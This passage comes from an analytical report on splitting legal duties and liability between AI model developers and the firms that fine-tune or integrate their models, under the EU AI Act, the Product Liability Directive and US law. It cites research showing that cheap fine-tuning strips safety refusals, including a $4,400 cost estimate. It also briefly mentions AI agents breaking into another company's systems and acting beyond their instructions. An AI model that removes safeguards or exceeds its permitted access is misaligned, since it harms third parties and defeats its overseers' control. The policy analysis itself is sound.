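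The fallback values are stricter than the ordinary test, sometimes much stricter. In the second row, an integrator that used 10²³ operations would be the provider of a new model only if the developer kept its figure secret. Developers could spare their customers this problem by publishing the figure.

The guidelines compare each modification with the original model, which seems to allow small changes to add up. If one firm modified a model using a quarter of the original computing power and a second firm then modified the result using the same amount, neither would cross the threshold on its own. It can also be unclear who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor, so the original developer may remain responsible.

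An integrator that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, summarise the new training content and apply a copyright policy to it. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes the new one does too. The integrator must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate and secure the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents.

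### How little fine-tuning it takes

Computing power can plausibly measure whether a model has learned much that is new, but it is a poor measure of whether the model is still safe, because small fine-tuning runs can greatly change how a model behaves.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a narrow programming task in which the answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile replies to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model almost never did. The questions were chosen to reveal the problem, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users would get such replies. But an integrator who fine-tuned a model this way might test only the programming task and never notice the problem.

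Harmless training data can also weaken safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on ordinary, well-meant examples made them somewhat more likely to comply with dangerous requests. Deliberate tampering has a much larger effect. The congressional report on Chinese models put the cost of removing most refusals from Zhipu's newest model at $4,400.

If a high-end chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the $4,400 buys about 3 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly 1/3,000 of the Commission's threshold for the model in the worked example. Reaching the threshold would cost around $14 million.

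Small training runs can also repair a model. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the kind of damage Betley and colleagues had found. This is encouraging for integrators, but it also confirms that the size of a training run is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

### Should the threshold be lower?

The European Commission has a reasonable defence of its high threshold. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, and many are fine-tuned copies of others, often made by students, hobbyists and small companies. If each of these developers became a model provider, they would have to write documents that few people would read, and regulators would struggle to find the cases that mattered. The Commission says on its Q&A page that the threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.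 It concedes in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking.

A limit on computing power is also predictable, because a firm can work out before it starts whether it will exceed the limit. Under a rule based on behaviour, every firm would have to test its model to learn whether the rule applied. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, considered both measuring differences in a model's capabilities or answers directly and relying on indirect signs, such as the amount of computing power or data used in fine-tuning. The study is part of a series that informed the guidelines.

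Both the firm that modifies a model and the original developer can still have responsibilities when the modification falls below the threshold. A firm that fine-tunes a model for recruitment is still the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it used. The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the ground that the original developer cannot foresee how modifications above it will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should allow for them in its own assessment. Before publishing the weights, for instance, the developer could measure how easily its safeguards can be removed.

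The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk leave out many products. A companion chatbot or a fitness coach is usually not high-risk, and most open-weight models are too small to be presumed to have systemic risk. If a firm fine-tunes one of these models for such a product and damages the model's safeguards, the Act gives neither the firm nor the original developer a specific duty to detect the damage.

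The Commission could close much of this gap, without treating small firms as model providers, by asking anyone who sells or publishes a fine-tuned model to rerun a short, standard set of safety questions and disclose the results. For most firms this would cost little more than the fine-tuning itself. It would help firms that remove safeguards by accident and customers choosing between their models, though it would not stop people who remove safeguards on purpose. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published Schnurr's paper, argues that legal duties should depend on meaningful changes in risk rather than minor technical adjustments. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards is technically minor but changes the risk a great deal.

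The guidelines may already allow some flexibility, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But the Commission's own questions and answers read more as if the figure were a fixed rule. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### California's rule for derivative models

California came close to adopting a different approach in SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A firm that fine-tuned one of them would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the fine-tuned model would have counted as a "derivative", and the original developer's duties would have extended to it.

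For a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold is almost the same as the European Commission's, which would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵. The two diverge for larger models. For one trained with 10²⁷ operations, the Commission's threshold rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶, while the Californian one would have stayed the same.

The more important difference is that SB 1047 explicitly addressed the original developer's responsibility after small modifications, which the Commission's guidelines only imply. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Opponents objected that a developer of open weights would be responsible for strangers' changes, much as if comma.ai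 were responsible for every fork of openpilot.

This objection has some force, but "reasonable care" does not require a guarantee. A developer that knows anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars can assess, before release, what the model could do without them. If it would help someone attack a power grid, publishing the weights is hard to defend, no matter who does the fine-tuning.

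Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it focused on the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about their safety work and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules.

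SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a firm becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule on derivatives, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with modest resources has no duties under it. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law more closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and is also aimed at large developers.

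Colorado chose an approach closer to Article 25. Its 2024 law on high-risk AI, as originally passed, gave separate duties to developers and deployers and counted a firm that intentionally and substantially modified a system as a developer. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

### When control, knowledge and capacity point to different firms

All these laws assign duties by role, but several proposals would base them on each firm's control, knowledge and capacity to act. Brown's report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, an article in the law journal SCRIPTed, broadly take this approach.

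A third proposal, a risk-management profile for general-purpose AI from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, advises a company to take on a safety task if it has the information and ability to help, or has much more of either than the other firms in the chain. Two firms can therefore have the same task, which provides a second chance to catch a mistake. The overlap also makes it easier for each firm to assume that the other has done the work, as the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed tended to do.

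Suppose a company with five engineers downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on friendly coaching conversations for a fitness app. The new version becomes less cautious and encourages a user to fast for two weeks. Each firm had part of the relevant knowledge, since the model's developer knew from research that fine-tuning can have this effect and the company knew what was in its training data. The developer, which employs a large safety team, had most of the capacity to address the risk, but the company controlled the app.

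Control should usually decide who has the main duty, because it is harder to transfer than knowledge or capacity. A developer can pass on its knowledge in a document or a set of test questions, and a small company can buy capacity by hiring a specialist, but only the company can change or switch off the model in its app. The company should therefore have to test the app before release, and the developer should have to warn it about the known effects of fine-tuning and supply a suitable test. If the company cannot afford even that testing, it should use the model without fine-tuning it.

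The division of responsibility changes if the company fine-tunes a model that the developer hosts. The developer then holds the weights of every customer's version and can run the same safety test on all of them before deploying them. Expecting thousands of small customers to do this separately would be wasteful. The company would still have to check how its app behaves with its own users.

The EU already has one rule roughly like this. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably produces it without "significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's regulation suggests that a provider that keeps effective control,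 for instance through a website, may also have to follow up and report misuse. When people get round the safeguards, the corrections expected under the law depend partly on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such material.

This rule handles small fine-tuning runs better than the one-third test. Someone who strips the safeguards from an image generator and offers the result for this purpose breaks the ban, no matter how little computing power the change took. The original provider's position is uncertain because the law does not define a significant technical modification. A cheap fine-tuning run that anyone can copy from a public guide should not count as one.

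Basing the duty on control has a serious drawback, because a developer can give up control of a model by publishing its weights. The duty therefore has to apply before release, while the developer still has a choice. The developer should test how the model behaves after modest fine-tuning, publish the results and keep the weights private if the danger is too great. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk arguably have to do this already, as part of their duty to assess and reduce those risks. Developers of smaller open-weight models do not, even though a five-person company is most likely to download their models.

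## Who pays when a product causes harm

Regulators can fine a firm that neglects its duties under the AI Act, but the fine does not compensate injured people, who usually have to make a claim under liability law. The EU is about to change its defective product rules so that they clearly cover software. In the United States, a federal court has applied an older doctrine on component suppliers to an AI developer, and several members of Congress want to change who pays.

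### What the European Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products that firms put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, few people noticed the new law when it passed, while AI companies were focused on the AI Act.

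Under Article 10 of the Directive, the victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the Directive's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a machine operator's lapse of concentration is foreseeable. A seller of driving software therefore could not avoid a claim simply by telling drivers to stay alert.

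Few victims could prove without help that an AI model was defective. Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions. An integrator that rents a hosted model may have little evidence about it to disclose, so a victim may need to sue the provider as well.

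Article 4 defines software as a product, and the preamble extends this to AI systems and to programs that people use through the cloud. The articles do not mention foundation models, but a component can be any intangible item that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it, including a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. A hosted model that writes a pharmacy chatbot's answers fits this description well. It is slightly less certain that downloadable weights do, because the preamble treats "the mere source code of software" as information rather than a product. A developer might argue that a file of weights is just information until someone runs it, though the same is true of any program on a disk.

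Under Article 8 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, both the firm that made a defective component and the firm that built it into the finished product are liable. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. Article 12 makes the liable firms jointly and severally liable, so the victim can demand the full amount from any of them. A firm that pays can seek reimbursement from the others under Article 14, but national law determines how much it can recover.

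Article 15 prevents firms from using contracts to limit their liability to an injured person, so disclaimers in software licences cannot defeat that person's claim. The disclaimers may still affect what one firm can recover from another, because Article 15 protects only the injured person.

### Control after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new Directive keeps this defence but removes it when the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises a change to the product, or can supply updates.

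Under this definition, the provider of a hosted model can hardly argue that a fault arose after the model left its control, because it still controls updates. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up that control, so a court would probably judge the model by its state at release.

comma.ai would have a reasonable defence if a fork introduced a fault. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to someone else's component merely by making it technically possible to add one, or by not prohibiting it. comma.ai could argue that letting owners install forks falls within this exception, and that it has no update control over a device that runs one.

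Article 8 also makes a firm liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. Product safety law may define which changes are substantial. Where it does not, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger or makes an existing one worse or different.

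This test does not depend on computing power, unlike the AI Act's one-third test. A firm that used little computing power to fine-tune away a model's safeguards and sold the result could therefore be liable as a manufacturer without being a model provider under the AI Act. Article 11 gives the firm a defence if it proves that the defect lay in a part of the product that its changes did not affect. A garage that replaces a car's brakes can often prove this about a defect in the steering, but it is much harder to prove for a neural network because fine-tuning may alter every parameter.

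### Late and uneven national laws

The directive binds governments, which must write it into their own law by 9 December 2026. The law firm Covington reported that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws by 17 August, while eight other countries had published bills. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. It is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

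When a country is late in writing a directive into its own law, victims can suffer, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, someone injured there by faulty software may have to rely on the old rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

The Directive is supposed to make national laws uniform, but the drafts already differ. Sweden regards the presumptions about defects as reversing the burden of proof in practice, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Lithuania's draft omitted the requirement that psychological harm be medically recognised.

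Finland's draft leaves out the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Covington lists nine countries that are keeping it. The defence may protect AI companies less than it seems, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company itself knew. A firm whose fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards in 2027 could hardly rely on it, since researchers described that effect in 2023.

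### One accident with five causes

Suppose a company sells a driverless shuttle bus to a town in 2027. The bus fails to stop for a pedestrian, whose injuries cost her €300,000 in medical bills and lost earnings. The table leaves out insurers, but in practice the bus's insurer might pay her first and then pursue the claim in her place, which Article 5 allows.

| Cause of the accident | Who owes the pedestrian money | Who bears the final cost | Main articles |
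|---|---|---|---|
| Defective detection software from a large commercial supplier | The bus maker and the supplier, each for the full amount | Normally the supplier | 8(1), 12(1), 14 |
| A fault in the bus maker's own design | The bus maker | The bus maker | 8(1)(a), 11(1)(f) |
| Faulty open-source code from a non-commercial project | The bus maker | The bus maker | 2(2), 8(1) |
| A safety update that the bus maker could have sent but did not | The bus maker | The bus maker, unless a supplier had promised it the fix | 4(5), 11(2)(c), 14 |
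| Defective detection software from a small supplier, where the bus maker has waived recourse | The bus maker and the supplier, each for the full amount | The bus maker | 8(1), 12(2), 15 |

If the defect were in a commercial component, the pedestrian would probably sue the bus maker, since its name is on the bus and she may never have heard of the supplier. The bus maker would then claim the money back from the supplier. If the bus maker were bankrupt, she could recover the full €300,000 from the supplier instead. The bus maker would bear the cost if the supplier were bankrupt. Joint liability moves the risk of one firm's bankruptcy from the victim to the other firm.

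**A fault in the integrator's design.** Here the software detects people reliably at 60 metres, but the bus brakes too gently to stop within that distance. The supplier's component is not defective. If the pedestrian sued the supplier, it could avoid liability under Article 11(1)(f) by proving that the fault lay in the design of the bus. A safety manual that specified the braking the software required would be good evidence. Without one, the pedestrian could argue that the software was defective because its instructions were inadequate, since Article 7 counts instructions as part of what makes a product safe.

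**Non-commercial open-source code.** The faulty code, which plans the bus's path, comes from a non-profit foundation. Under Article 2(2), the Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, only the firm that built the code into its product can be liable. The bus maker cannot recover its losses from the foundation under the Directive, and the disclaimer in the code's licence would make it harder to claim on other grounds. If the bus maker had paid another company for a supported version, that company would be a commercial supplier and could also be liable.

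The meaning of "commercial" is less clear for free software from a business. The preamble treats software as commercial if the supplier charges for it or uses people's personal data for purposes beyond improving its security or compatibility. But Article 4 also includes free products that a firm supplies in the course of business. Januschewsky, who develops software in Austria, suspects that a free tool on a company's website would not be exempt, but is unsure. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss raise the same question, because both companies also sell access to models. These models look considerably more commercial than a volunteer project, and a court could well treat them as commercial.

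**A missing safety update.** After the sale, attackers find a way to disable the bus's obstacle detection. The bus maker could send a fix but does not, and an attack causes the accident. Article 11(2)(c) prevents the maker from arguing that the bus was safe when sold, and under Article 13 the attackers' involvement does not reduce what the maker owes. If the maker had supplied a fix and the town had not installed it, the preamble suggests that the maker would not be liable. The pedestrian would then have to claim against the town under traffic or negligence law.

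Article 12(2) lets a small software supplier agree with its customer that the customer will not seek recourse. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting linked companies. A well-funded AI start-up with few staff and little revenue could therefore qualify. The waiver does not stop the pedestrian from suing the supplier, which would then have to pay her and try to recover the money from the bus maker. The supplier would be wise to obtain a promise of reimbursement as well as a waiver.

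The German and Slovak drafts left out the rule on small suppliers. According to Covington, Germany's government thought the rule unnecessary because contract law already covers such agreements. By the same logic, large suppliers may be able to obtain waivers too. A five-person company that accepts a model developer's standard terms could then have to pay for the developer's mistake, unless national rules on unfair contract terms prevent it. That would be the opposite of what Article 12(2) is meant to achieve. Component makers also have concerns, and the Bundesrat (2026), the upper house of the German parliament, singled them out when it commented on the costs of the reform.

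### Losses outside the Directive

Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Victims cannot claim for the defective product itself, property they use only for work, or data they use even partly for work.

The preamble rules out claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. If a faulty recruitment tool rejected an applicant because of her sex, she would get nothing under the Directive. The owner of a BLU phone whose text messages went to a server in China would also have no claim, because copying data does not destroy it. Both might still have rights under other laws.

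AI agents that handle money fall largely outside the Directive as well. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it merely loses the customer's money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. ActuIA also reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear any losses its AI agent causes.

Companies cannot claim compensation as victims under the Directive. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under it even if it had already applied. Article 11 also exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so harm caused during internal testing may go uncompensated even when the victim is a private person.

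In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, which can cover some of these other losses. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). The dispute has since revived. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

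*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties split over the matter later that month. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison is imperfect, because the Product Liability Directive will already cover an AI product that burns down a house. Her argument for a law that covers testing and development is stronger. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But that Act mainly gives firms duties and regulators powers, and does not create a right to compensation.

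### When American suppliers are liable

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, which judges have developed case by case. It makes manufacturers and sellers pay for the harm caused by unreasonably dangerous products. The legal website Lawfare argues that this approach suits AI because a court can examine the defect in the product instead of the developer's practices, which are often opaque.

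The law had to adapt as manufacturing became more fragmented. Henry Ford bought iron mines and rubber plantations to control what went into his cars, but a manufacturer today may depend on dozens of suppliers, as Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Product Liability In A Complicated World* describes. Courts apply the component parts doctrine to decide whether those suppliers are liable for harm caused by the finished product.

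The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1998, contains the best-known statement of the doctrine. A supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

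The supplier of a component is generally not liable for harm caused by the finished product unless the component itself was defective or the supplier helped design it into the product in a way that made the product defective. In *Zaza v. Marquess and Nell* (1996), boiling water from a tank burned a worker at a coffee plant in New Jersey. The tank's manufacturer had followed the specifications it was given, and the completed system lacked necessary safety devices. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the tank on its own was not defective.

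Under the *Restatement*, giving technical advice about a component does not by itself amount to substantial participation. Designing a component specifically for the finished product, or helping to change the product so that the component fits, can be enough. An AI developer that offers a standard API and answers support questions would probably not count as a substantial participant. It might if its engineers fine-tune a model for a hospital's triage tool and help write the tool's instructions.

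It is harder to say when a foundation model is defective in itself. The *Restatement* treats basic raw materials such as sand as incapable of defective design, because their suitability depends on what the buyer does with them. Developers train their models to respond in particular ways, so a developer's argument that a general-purpose model is similar would not be very convincing. OpenAI's over-agreeable version of GPT-4o, for example, could have flattered the users of any product built on it, even though the integrators did not choose that behavior.

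*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies the law on components and raw materials to the firms that program, fine-tune and deploy AI systems. It suggests that courts consider each firm's expertise, how much it contributed to the harm, and whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk. It also suggests that they consider where the system operates and at what stage a safety measure would have been most efficient.

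In the case of the five-person company whose fitness app encouraged a user to fast, these factors could make the model's developer, the company or both liable. The factors are sensible, but they make the outcome hard to predict, which is a problem for a company trying to buy insurance. Foreseeability may be the easiest to establish, because a developer whose usage policy has rules on medical advice knows that people will ask its model for it.

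### Google and Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a prominent attempt to hold an AI developer liable as a component maker. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. That October she sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

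Google did not run Character.AI, but it had close links to Character Technologies, the company that did. Both founders had worked on language models at Google before leaving to start the company. Google had supplied it with cloud computing, and in August 2024 Google licensed its technology and rehired both founders.

The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the claims. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they could make the defendant liable. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

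Garcia alleged that the app's defects came partly from its underlying language model and that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google replied that it had not designed or managed Character.AI. Judge Conway found the allegations sufficient to let two claims against Google proceed, one for its role as a component maker and one for aiding and abetting wrongdoing by Character Technologies.

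No jury decided whether the allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, as did families in several similar cases. Other courts do not have to follow Judge Conway's ruling, and few model developers are as close to an integrator as Google allegedly was to Character Technologies. The publisher of a freely downloadable model could argue that it neither knew of the app nor helped design it, but it might still face a claim that the model itself was defective.

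### Bills that would change who pays

The AI LEAD Act would settle some of the questions in Garcia's case by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other grounds. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would take on a developer's liability. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

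Like the European division, this one makes the developer responsible for its own system and whoever makes a substantial change responsible for the result. Much would depend on how courts interpreted "substantial", especially for cheap fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This could help victims poorly served by product liability law, such as a company hacked by a runaway agent during a test. It would also move costs from integrators to developers when an agent exceeds its instructions. However, when an integrator gives an agent a vague goal and access to its payment system, both firms contribute to what the agent does, and neither may want the result. Courts would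 have to decide whether the agent's actions in such cases count as unintended.

Another group of senators, from both parties, wants civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Holding users liable is reasonable if they ignored obvious dangers, but a small firm cannot inspect a hosted model for a hidden tendency to break into other companies' computers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc.

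Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used their tool to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limits and keep it up to date. This seems fair when a doctor ignores a documented weakness, but much less fair when the developer changes the model overnight and introduces an undocumented fault.

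A more moderate proposal, summarised by The Living Library, would make firms along the AI supply chain share liability if the victim can show fault. Courts would give victims better access to evidence, ease or shift the burden of proof, and apply stricter rules in some cases. This would be gentler on careful developers than the European Directive. But a victim could still receive no compensation if the product was dangerous even though every firm had acted reasonably.

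### The dispute over open release

Many open-source developers object that upstream liability would discourage them from releasing models. A company that publishes a model's weights may earn nothing from the copies, and it can't monitor or correct them. If it could owe millions for an accident in a stranger's product, it might keep the weights private or offer only an API. Universities and small laboratories would have even more reason to stop releasing models, because one lawsuit might bankrupt them.

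The history of medical implants partly supports this objection. In the 1980s the American company Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. Courts largely sided with DuPont because the Teflon itself was not defective, but the company still had to pay for years of litigation over a few cents' worth of material in each implant. It stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers also withdrew.

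DuPont could refuse risky customers and keep selling Teflon for frying pans. The publisher of a freely downloadable model cannot choose its users, so its safest response may be not to publish.

But the Vitek case also shows the problem with protecting suppliers. DuPont had ample money and a good legal defence, while Vitek, the company responsible, had no money left. Similarly, the maker of a dangerous AI app might have five employees and no insurance, but have built the app on a model from Meta, OpenAI or Alibaba. If the law shields the model's developer completely, the victim can claim only against the app's maker, the party least able to pay.

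The European Union's Directive is a reasonable compromise. It exempts volunteers and non-commercial projects, and it holds a firm that substantially modifies a model liable for its changes. A commercial developer remains liable for faults that were in its model at release. This liability should not deter a careful company from publishing, but uncertainty over which free releases are commercial might. Courts could reduce this uncertainty by treating a free model as commercial when it clearly promotes the developer's paid services.

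This compromise does not help someone injured by non-commercial code in the product of a bankrupt company. Article 8(5) allows governments to set up compensation schemes for such victims but does not require them to. Requiring integrators in dangerous fields to carry insurance, as drivers already must, would be more reliable. The victim would then get paid whether the faulty code came from a volunteer or a large company.

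In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which broadly protects suppliers of implant materials from liability unless they also made or sold the implant, or their material failed to meet the agreed specification. Lawmakers could offer similar protection to developers that publish open model weights. A general-purpose model has no complete specification to meet, but the developer could publish its safety test results, including how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards, and lose the protection if those results were false.

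## How the split changes incentives to invest in safety

A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. How the law divides the cost between a platform provider and an integrator therefore affects how much each spends on safety, as well as who compensates the victim. Economists usually study this with simple game-theory models, and two recent papers apply the method to AI supply chains.

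### The least-cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan list his work among the earliest in the economic study of accident law.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot sometimes misses dangerous combinations of medicines, causing €100,000 of harm in an average year. The developer of the underlying AI model could remove the fault for €20,000 a year, and the pharmacy could catch the same errors with a filter for €40,000 a year. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will remove the fault. If the pharmacy has to pay, it will buy the filter, which is just as safe but costs €20,000 more. The pharmacy could instead pay the developer €30,000 a year to remove the fault, and both would gain. But a small customer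 can rarely negotiate like this with a large AI company, so the law's choice of who pays for the harm affects whether the cheaper fix is used.

The rule works here because one measure is enough, but it fails when both firms need to act. Suppose each firm can take a precaution that costs €25,000 a year and prevents €40,000 of harm, whatever the other firm does.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total cost |
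|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| One firm | €25,000 | €60,000 | €85,000 |
| Both firms | €50,000 | €20,000 | €70,000 |

Both firms should take care. If the law puts all the harm on the developer, however, only the developer acts, because the pharmacy has no reason to, and the total cost of harm and precautions is €85,000. An equal split is worse, though it looks fairer. Each firm would have to spend €25,000 to save only €20,000, half of the harm it prevents, so neither acts and the total rises to €100,000.

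No other split would lead both firms to take care either. A firm will take care only if it bears at least 62.5% of the harm, because 62.5% of €40,000 is €25,000. The two shares would therefore have to total at least 125%, but they can't exceed 100%.

### Why dividing one loss leaves too little incentive

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this problem arises generally in teams whose members share what they produce and cannot see how hard the others work. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof in detail. At the best level of effort, the last bit of work costs a member exactly as much as it adds to the team's output, so a member who skips work worth €1,000 saves €1,000. Nobody can tell who skipped it, so the pay scheme can deter everyone only by cutting each member's pay by €1,000. In a team of five, the cuts would total €5,000. But output has fallen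 by only €1,000, and a scheme that always pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay by no more than that.

Holmstrom's solution is to stop balancing the budget. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise, and the team gives up whatever is left over. In the example of the developer and the pharmacy, a regulator could do something similar by imposing fines on top of compensation. Fines worth slightly more than a quarter of the harm, shared equally, would persuade both firms to take care. But firms facing more than the full cost of an accident have an extra reason to hide it.

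Another solution is a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If the pharmacy has taken its precaution and the developer has not, the developer must pay for all the remaining harm, €60,000 a year, so it prefers to spend €25,000 on its own precaution. The pharmacy faces the same choice, so both take care. Victims then bear the last €20,000 of harm themselves, which is a serious disadvantage. The rule also works only if a court can determine who was careless, which is often the hardest question in a case involving a chain of AI components.

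### A game between one provider and one integrator

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when a regulator sets minimum safety levels, or floors, instead of dividing a loss. Their game has a provider, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and an integrator, which adapts it for a particular use. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the provider, the integrator, both or neither.
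2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The provider raises the AI model's safety from zero to a level *s₀*.
4. The integrator raises it further, to *s₁*.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the firms share it.

Either firm can also walk away, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

*Provider's payoff = δrs₁ − c₀s₀²*

*Integrator's payoff = (1 − δ)rs₁ − c₁(s₁ − s₀)²*

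Here *δ* is the provider's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue per unit of safety, and *c₀* and *c₁* determine how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs a firm more than the last.

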